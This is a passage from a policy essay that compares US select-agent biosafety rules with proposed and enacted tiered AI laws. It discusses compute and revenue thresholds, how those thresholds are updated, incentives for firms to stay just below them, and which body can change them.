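Later American reviews have also been slow. CDC (2024) sought early comments in 2020 and published its proposal in January 2024. The final rules, which took effect a year later, moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1 and removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, a group of bacteria that infect livestock and people. APHIS (2024), the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health agency, said the removals would help research on vaccines and diagnostic tests. Under the agency's rule in the Federal Register (2024), the two years run from the end of one review to the start of the next, so a review can meet the deadline however long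 it takes.

### What the rules cost

A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2010 tried to measure the effect of the 2001 and 2002 laws on research. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman, of Carnegie Mellon University, counted papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, and compared the counts with the funding for each subject. They left out papers that the rules would not affect, such as review articles. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent. Morse reports their averages, and the last column is calculated from them.

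| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Since the cost of *Klebsiella* papers rose too, some of the increase must have had other causes. A rough correction divides the rise for anthrax by the rise for *Klebsiella*:

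(17 ÷ 3) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) ≈ 3.7.

The same calculation for Ebola gives about 1.5. Even these lower figures probably overstate the effect of the laws. Morse points out that the study did not consider the kind of research being done, and that animal experiments in high-security laboratories had become more expensive. Morse helped lead the committee that designed the original rules, and so has some reason to defend them, but this objection is sound. Funding for research on select agents also grew rapidly after the 2001 attacks, and research often produces less per dollar when funding rises suddenly. The same laws covered both organisms, so they cannot easily explain why the cost rose so much more for anthrax than for Ebola, unless Ebola laboratories already had most of the required security.

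Still, researchers who had to comply said the rules were a burden. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some told Casman the paperwork made their work take twice as long. They had to record the exact volume of a sample even when moving it between containers in the same laboratory. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) says that two other feared outcomes, a mass exodus of American scientists and control of the field by a small group of institutions, did not occur. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated.

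The benefits are harder to measure, because nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. Laboratories filed 727 reports of possible losses or releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments.

All of these cost figures predate Tier 1. They measure the cost of applying the same rules to every listed agent. That cost is a reason to try tiers, but the figures cannot show whether Tier 1 made research cheaper.

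### Can anyone predict danger from a genetic sequence?

A list of named organisms works less well once laboratories can build a virus from its genetic sequence or combine parts of several viruses. In 2006 a federal advisory board asked whether officials could instead regulate organisms by features predicted from their genetic sequences. A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, concluded in 2010 that such a system was not feasible.

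The committee's main reason was that danger depends on how thousands of genes interact with a host's body and the environment, not on any single gene. Some criteria for listing, such as whether a treatment exists, are not biological. The National Research Council wrote that "the only reliable predictor" of a pathogen's hazard was experience with it, and that this might not change for decades, or even more than a century. It also warned against research aimed specifically at predicting which sequences would be dangerous, because anyone who could predict that could also design a weapon.

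The committee thought a computer could do an easier task, which was to compare a new sequence with those of listed agents and check how many of the necessary parts it contains and how similar they are. A company that makes DNA to order could use this to determine whether a customer's sequence counts as a select agent, but not whether the organism could infect anyone.

AI systems such as AlphaFold have since become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, so the committee's timescale may be too long. But its report ranked single proteins as the simplest case and the behaviour of a pathogen inside a host as the hardest.

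*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the select-agent rules still cover only whole genomes and leave out shorter sequences that could also be dangerous.

In July 2026, the White House moved away from named pathogens in its rules for research funding. Its new policy bars federal money for experiments that could seriously harm society and that aim at, or substantially risk, one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or helping it to defeat a vaccine. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, says that the policy replaces oversight based on a limited list of pathogens. A policy based on outcomes covers new organisms better than a list can, but scientists and their institutions must first judge for themselves whether an experiment might have such an outcome. The 2010 report suggests that they will often find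 this hard.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

Morse and the National Research Council wrote about microbes, so any lesson for AI is an inference from their evidence. The closest parallel is that a regulator cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities from its training compute, just as a biologist cannot predict from a genetic sequence alone whether a virus will cause an epidemic. However, capability tests are more practical for AI than for pathogens, because a developer can run thousands of tests within days of training a model, whereas the best evidence about how a virus spreads among people comes from outbreaks.

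Listing by name is poorly suited to AI models. The select-agent list had 65 entries in 2015, most of them organisms that scientists had studied for decades. New AI models appear every few months, and other developers soon match them. If officials took as long to list a model as they took to list SARS, the model would be obsolete well before they finished.

Biosafety rules deal with novelty better than most AI laws do. Under the draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a laboratory would need NIH's approval before working with a novel agent that has no risk group or recommended containment level. A microbe's absence from the lists would not put it in risk group 1. Under most AI laws, by contrast, the developer of a model below the compute threshold usually has no special duties, however little anyone knows about the model. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft came closer to the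 biosafety approach by requiring permits for any system near the frontier.

Models also change after release, when users train them further. The NIH draft has a sensible rule for modified microbes. The scientist starts with the risk of the parent organism and then has to consider whether the modification makes it more or less dangerous. A similar rule for AI would start a modified model in its parent's tier. Someone who trained a top-tier model to stop refusing dangerous requests would then have to assess the result, which the European Commission's guidelines usually do not require.

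But such a rule would also catch thousands of harmless modifications. The select-agent program exempts specific weakened strains, including a vaccine strain of anthrax. An AI regulator could similarly exempt common kinds of modification, but the exemption would have to exclude any kind that could weaken a model's safeguards. NIH is unsure how well its own categories work for modified agents. It asked the public whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly for genetically modified agents.

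A larger difference is that anyone can copy a model's weights perfectly in very little time, while a thief needs skill and equipment to grow more bacteria from a stolen vial. Morse reports a related limit on the select-agent rules: people with some training can isolate many of the listed microbes from nature. The rules are most useful for agents such as smallpox, which no longer circulates. By the same reasoning, controls on who may possess a model can work while its weights are on a few companies' servers, but lose most of their value once someone publishes the weights.

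During the 2001 anthrax investigation, officials knew about transfers but not about everything laboratories had in their freezers. AI laws whose duties begin at release leave a similar gap, because a developer can keep a dangerous model in-house. Requiring developers to register dangerous models they possess, even if unreleased, would close that gap.

Tier 1's security duties may be the easiest part of biosafety law to adapt. The select-agent program had approved only about 13,000 people at the end of 2012, and the number of employees who can copy a frontier model's weights is probably small enough for the government to vet too. Vetting a chatbot's millions of users would be impractical. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects its unreleased weights but sets no minimum precautions. A legislature could require background checks, monitoring for insider threats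 and a maximum response time for the strongest models, without restricting how the public uses them.

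## What is gained and lost by fixing tiers in law?

A developer that grades its own models can change the grades, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, but it can't repeal a statute. The New York Legislature gave a related reason for the RAISE Act in its findings: the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all developers were publishing consistent and sufficient information.

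A law binds a company more tightly when it states a duty itself than when it refers to a document the company writes. New York's Act does both. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which no developer can extend. But, as in California, a large developer that finds its own framework inconvenient can rewrite it and publish its reasons. The fine for breaking a framework is therefore mostly a risk for companies that don't revise the framework first.

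A statute also protects the officials who enforce it. *Congress moves at tech pace* compares two American bodies that investigate failures. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, has lasted about sixty years under both parties because Congress gave it duties and funding by law. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 and modeled on it, rested only on an executive order. In January 2025 a departmental memo dissolved it partway through its investigation of a major intrusion into telecom companies. Biden's AI reporting duty, which also rested on an executive order, ended the same month.

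Law can also put competitors on equal terms. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and it takes six weeks to test properly whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. If testing is voluntary, a company that tests gives its rival a six-week lead. Requiring both to test removes that disadvantage, but only when both companies are in the same tier. Under the state laws, for example, a rival with $400 million in revenue doesn't need a framework.

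Fixed tiers also make the law somewhat more predictable for companies. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a vague definition leads some companies to do more than the law requires and others to break it by accident, and that both spend money on litigation. With a clear threshold, a company can work out its duties before it commits to a training run.

Fixing tiers in law also makes enforcement simpler, because officials only have to prove that a company belonged to a tier and missed a duty, not that its model was dangerous. However, the penalty has to be large enough to matter. A large developer that never files New York's ownership statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for the upper tier.

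### What common tiers would add

In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society about standard risk tiers for AI. The memo defines these tiers as categories of expected harm, each with safeguards that developers agree on in advance. Most of the legal tiers described so far depend instead on compute or money.

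Their main argument for common tiers is that the public bears the risk from all companies together, while each company reports on its own risk in its own terms. A simple calculation shows why this matters. If each of five companies accepts a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9 percent a year.

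Nobody can do this calculation while one company uses "critical capability levels", another uses "high" and "critical" risk, and neither gives a probability. Common tiers would also let outsiders compare safeguards, and would force governments to say how much risk they are willing to accept.

The participants agreed that companies should not make that last decision alone. Caputo and colleagues assign it to governments and public deliberation, and report a consensus that the current mix of corporate, governmental and outside oversight is probably not the best. They do not settle how a society should choose its limit.

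Measurement is another obstacle. One proposal is to use numerical estimates of likelihood and severity where possible, representative scenarios where the numbers are too uncertain, and capability tests where scenarios don't work either. Numerical estimates are best suited to hacking, because security specialists have long experience of measuring it and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones. The severity of losing control of a model is much harder to estimate, and damage to fundamental rights may never be measurable in numbers. A single set of tiers for all these dangers would therefore combine numerical estimates with qualitative judgements.

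Uncertain estimates also require a safety margin. Suppose the limit for a tier is a 1 percent yearly chance of a serious attack, and estimates of this kind are often wrong by a factor of three. A model with an estimated risk of 0.5 percent should then go into the next tier up, since its true risk could be 1.5 percent. Caputo and colleagues want larger margins in the higher tiers. This is sensible, but officials will then put some acceptable models in too high a tier, and the developers of those models will object.

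The memo describes two ways to attach safeguards to a tier. Under a "risk budget", a company chooses any combination of safeguards that brings the risk down to the accepted level, so it benefits from finding cheaper ones. Under the other approach, a regulator prescribes the safeguards. Prescribing safeguards makes more sense while nobody can measure how much each one helps, or if the regulator doesn't trust companies to balance cost against risk. It may be worth requiring companies to protect model weights from theft regardless of the cost.

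The participants also discussed whether a model's benefits should count in its favour. Caputo and colleagues think they eventually should, but they think researchers can't yet reliably compare benefits with risks, so a standard should concentrate on harm for now. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a year later, directs verifiers to compare a model's benefits with its risks.

Their last difficulty is when to classify a model. They want developers to do it before training, at checkpoints during training, before release, and again whenever the model's abilities or the outside threat change. A new way of getting past safeguards could then move an old model into a higher tier. The American state laws have no such mechanism. Under them, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations stays below the threshold unless its developer trains it further.

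### How thresholds go stale

American export controls on supercomputers show the risk of writing a technical threshold into law. In the 1990s, the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. According to *Legal Considerations*, ordinary commercial computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the unit itself stopped being a useful measure, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

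Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and officials can respond by changing the compute threshold in an AI law. Newer training methods also weaken the link between compute and ability, and that problem requires a new kind of test, which an agency with permission to adjust only the threshold could not adopt.

Dollar thresholds go out of date more slowly. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $370 million in today's money, so the states' upper tier will gradually cover somewhat smaller companies. A legislature could prevent this by indexing the figure to inflation.

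### Staying just below a threshold

Duties jump at a tier's boundary, so a company near it has a reason to stay below. Economists have measured this effect in French labour law, where many rules begin when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found more firms than expected just below that size and fewer just above it. It estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Its main estimate of the loss to the economy was 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

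Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* that much of the cluster came from firms under-reporting their workforce. The real effect on firm size was therefore smaller than it had seemed, but compliance with the law was also lower.

American banks behaved similarly after the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and even stricter rules on those with more than $50 billion. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below these thresholds slowed their growth.

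In 2018 Congress raised the upper asset threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which rules to apply to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers, but it also found that the way it had carried out the 2018 law had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have faced stricter liquidity requirements and stress tests sooner.

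The French and banking studies compared large numbers of firms, whereas *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the top tier of the FRONTIER Act at roughly five companies. That is too few to detect a cluster statistically, so any estimate for AI has to rest on reasoning about incentives.

Those incentives suggest that companies will rarely limit their revenue to stay under a threshold. A developer whose sales are about to grow from $400 million to $2 billion would have to turn away $1.5 billion in business to stay under $500 million, and it would save only the cost of a framework and perhaps an audit. A compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations can get below the American threshold by cutting 5 percent of them, probably with little loss in the model's ability. It would do so only if the duties were a real burden, which is unlikely in the states'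 lower tier but very likely under a licensing law or a ban.

The evidence on under-reporting may be more relevant, because developers estimate their own training compute, whereas accountants check revenue. The European Commission tolerates an error of 30 percent in these estimates, so a developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations could report 9 × 10^24 and stay within the margin. Officials should therefore look hardest at models reported just under a threshold.

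The banking case suggests a different lesson, although it is a single case. Raising a threshold removes scrutiny from companies between the old and new levels, and one of them may grow quickly before officials react. AI companies can grow faster than banks. Smaller increases in obligations between tiers would help, since a company would gain less by avoiding each one. The FRONTIER Act's three tiers partly achieve this, but every extra tier adds a boundary for companies and officials to argue over.

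### False comfort below the line

Customers and officials may mistakenly assume that a model outside the upper tier is safe, because a legal class sounds like the result of an inspection. Most models have had no official inspection. Newsom raised this danger in his veto of SB 1047, but no study has measured how often people make this assumption.

A limit on individual items can also miss their combined effect. In a letter about chip exports to China, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", meaning that a country could assemble enormous computing power from chips that each met the rules. Similarly, a developer could combine several AI models that each fall below a threshold into a system more dangerous than any of them. The American definitions count each model's compute separately.

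A law could reduce the false comfort by letting officials place models below the threshold in the higher tier, as the EU does. It could also require developers in every tier to report serious incidents.

### Who can move the thresholds?

The table compares the updating rules of the main schemes as their drafters wrote them, including those that never became law.

| Scheme | Who can change the thresholds | Direction | Review |
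|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Commerce Department | Either | Regular, with no fixed interval |
| Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | The new AI agency | Either, but tightening is easier | Every year |
| S. 5616 (defunct Senate bill) | Congress, on Commerce's recommendation | Either | At least every two years |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, from 2027, for compute; the legislature for cost | Either | No fixed interval |
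| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Either | As technology develops |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The government, by decree | Either | No fixed interval |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature | Either | Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, due from January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The legislature | Either | Yearly recommendations from the new state office, from January 2028 |
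| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | The Under Secretary for AI Security | Up only, unless Congress acts | At least every two years |

A delegated act lets the Commission change technical parts of an EU law much faster than a full amendment would. Elected politicians keep a veto, because the European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object and either can block the act. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of ability, so it could respond if compute stopped being a useful measure.

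The American states chose to give their legislatures more control over the tiers, which makes the tiers slower to change. New York's office can write rules, but the Act gives it no express power to change the figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Illinois also writes both figures into its statute. Legislators can ignore a recommendation to change the figures, and in an election year they may have little time to consider one.

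### A threshold that can only rise

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary may "by regulation increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending. The bill gives no power to lower them. Every two years the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published.

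The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others, and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. These requirements conflict with the limit on the Under Secretary's power to set thresholds. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to build a dangerous model, so a threshold has to fall to keep covering the same danger.

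Suppose that when the Act takes effect, a dangerous ability requires 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it reaches 10^26 after one year. At a tenfold yearly fall, it gets there in less than six months. With the slower rate, the position at the first two-yearly review would be

(3 × 10^26) ÷ 3^2 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

The Under Secretary could then publish a finding that the threshold was three times too high to cover this ability, but could not lower it, only leave it alone, raise it or ask Congress for help. A company that had never trained a larger model could build the dangerous model without having any duties under the Act.

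A mistaken increase might also be permanent. If officials raised the threshold to 10^27 and wanted to reverse the change a year later, a company could argue that going back to 10^26 was a decrease, which the Act does not allow. The officials could answer that they were only withdrawing their own rule, and the Act doesn't settle which reading is correct.

There is a reasonable case for letting officials raise thresholds. As computing gets cheaper, more companies each year will cross 10^26 operations with models well behind the best. An official who can raise the threshold can keep attention on the strongest models. Companies are also assured that no official will extend the Act to smaller developers without a vote in Congress. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", which may reassure members who distrust agencies. Because of inflation, raising the revenue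 and spending thresholds is often the right correction.

*Congress moves at tech pace* proposes reversing the rule so that officials could lower the compute threshold instead of raising it. Its author's organization, the Canary Institute, planned to send the sponsors comments. The change would let officials respond when better algorithms reduce the compute a capable model needs, but they could not exempt models that have become harmless. A better rule would let officials move the threshold in either direction within limits, for example between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and require a vote in Congress for anything beyond them.

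Lowering the compute threshold would burden small companies less than it might seem. A run of 3.3 × 10^25 operations costs about $57 million on the assumptions used earlier for licensing. A developer newly above the threshold would have only the lowest tier's duties, unless it also met the revenue and AI spending tests.

### Numbers in a statute

A threshold is most secure against legal challenge when the legislature writes the number into the law itself. *Legal Considerations* explains that companies can challenge an agency's definition for exceeding the powers Congress gave it, but they can't use that argument against Congress's own definition. Voters also know who is responsible for the choice. A fixed number protects the scheme against officials who may later try to weaken it, because they can't quietly raise the threshold until nobody qualifies.

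The disadvantage of fixing tiers in law is that their thresholds are slow to change. A revenue threshold can last a decade with an adjustment for inflation, but a compute threshold may be badly wrong within two or three years, and a busy Congress could take longer than that to correct it. Statutory thresholds therefore work much better for company size than for model ability.

### Numbers set by an agency

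Agencies can hire specialists and can usually change a rule faster than Congress can change a law. But an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer them, issue a final rule and wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. White House review of important rules can add several months. Congress could shorten these steps or set a deadline, and an agency can skip some of them for good cause.

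Suppose the process takes a year, followed by the FRONTIER Act's 180-day wait. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls about fivefold over those 18 months, so a threshold that was right when the agency proposed it would be far too high when it took effect. The agency could avoid this by adopting a schedule in advance that changed the threshold every year unless officials found a reason to stop it. The biosafety record shows that even a compulsory review every two years can fall behind schedule.

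American courts have also narrowed what agencies may do. Until 2024, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright*, so judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute about motors. An energy law let the Department of Energy set standards for a "small electric motor" without expressly letting it define the term. In 2010 the department defined it to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. A court today would decide which side had read the law better, and the department might lose.

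A federal law on "frontier models" could lead to the same argument if it copied the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which compared later models' performance with that of 2024's largest models. Unless Congress said who could calculate the equivalent compute for each year, a developer could challenge every new figure.

Congress can prevent most such challenges by expressly telling an agency to define the class and update it. Even then, courts may limit large changes under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability test, because a new kind of system needs very little compute. A sceptical court might rule that general permission to set "technical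 conditions" did not cover this change. A careful statute would therefore state that the agency may adopt capability tests later.

These are federal doctrines, so they do not directly restrict New York's office. They also don't threaten the FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds, because the Act grants it explicitly. But they make it very unlikely that an Under Secretary could find an implied power to lower thresholds.

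An agency could avoid some updating if a model's tier depended on how well officials understood it. American chemical law works a little like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances already in use, and anything not on the list counts as new and faces extra requirements. Under a similar rule for AI, a model would leave the upper tier once officials knew its abilities and risks well enough. But deciding when they know enough would probably require another proxy or a formal procedure.

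### Broad principles

A principle sets a goal for a company and leaves the method open. Schuett and colleagues give the example "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and contrast it with a rule requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. A principle still applies when a new danger appears that no protocol covers. It also makes it harder for a company to meet every formal requirement while ignoring an obvious problem. But companies can't be sure what will satisfy a principle, and enforcement costs more because officials have to judge each case.

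Their advice to begin with principles and add rules later rests partly on two assumptions. The first is that officials are better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at writing detailed rules in advance. This seems right for a new kind of model, since an official can question the developer about a real design. But officials need the skill and access to do so, and a company can exploit a principle if nobody competent enforces it. The second assumption is that frontier developers can handle legal uncertainty. Large companies with many lawyers probably can, but a start-up that has just crossed a compute threshold may find it harder.

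They accept that a heavier use of rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong, and that the level of detail can vary by requirement. A legislature could therefore fix the revenue figures, let an agency raise or lower the compute threshold, and use a principle for the decision to release a model, where good practice is still developing. It could already write firm rules for security measures that specialists understand well, such as limiting which employees can copy a model's weights.
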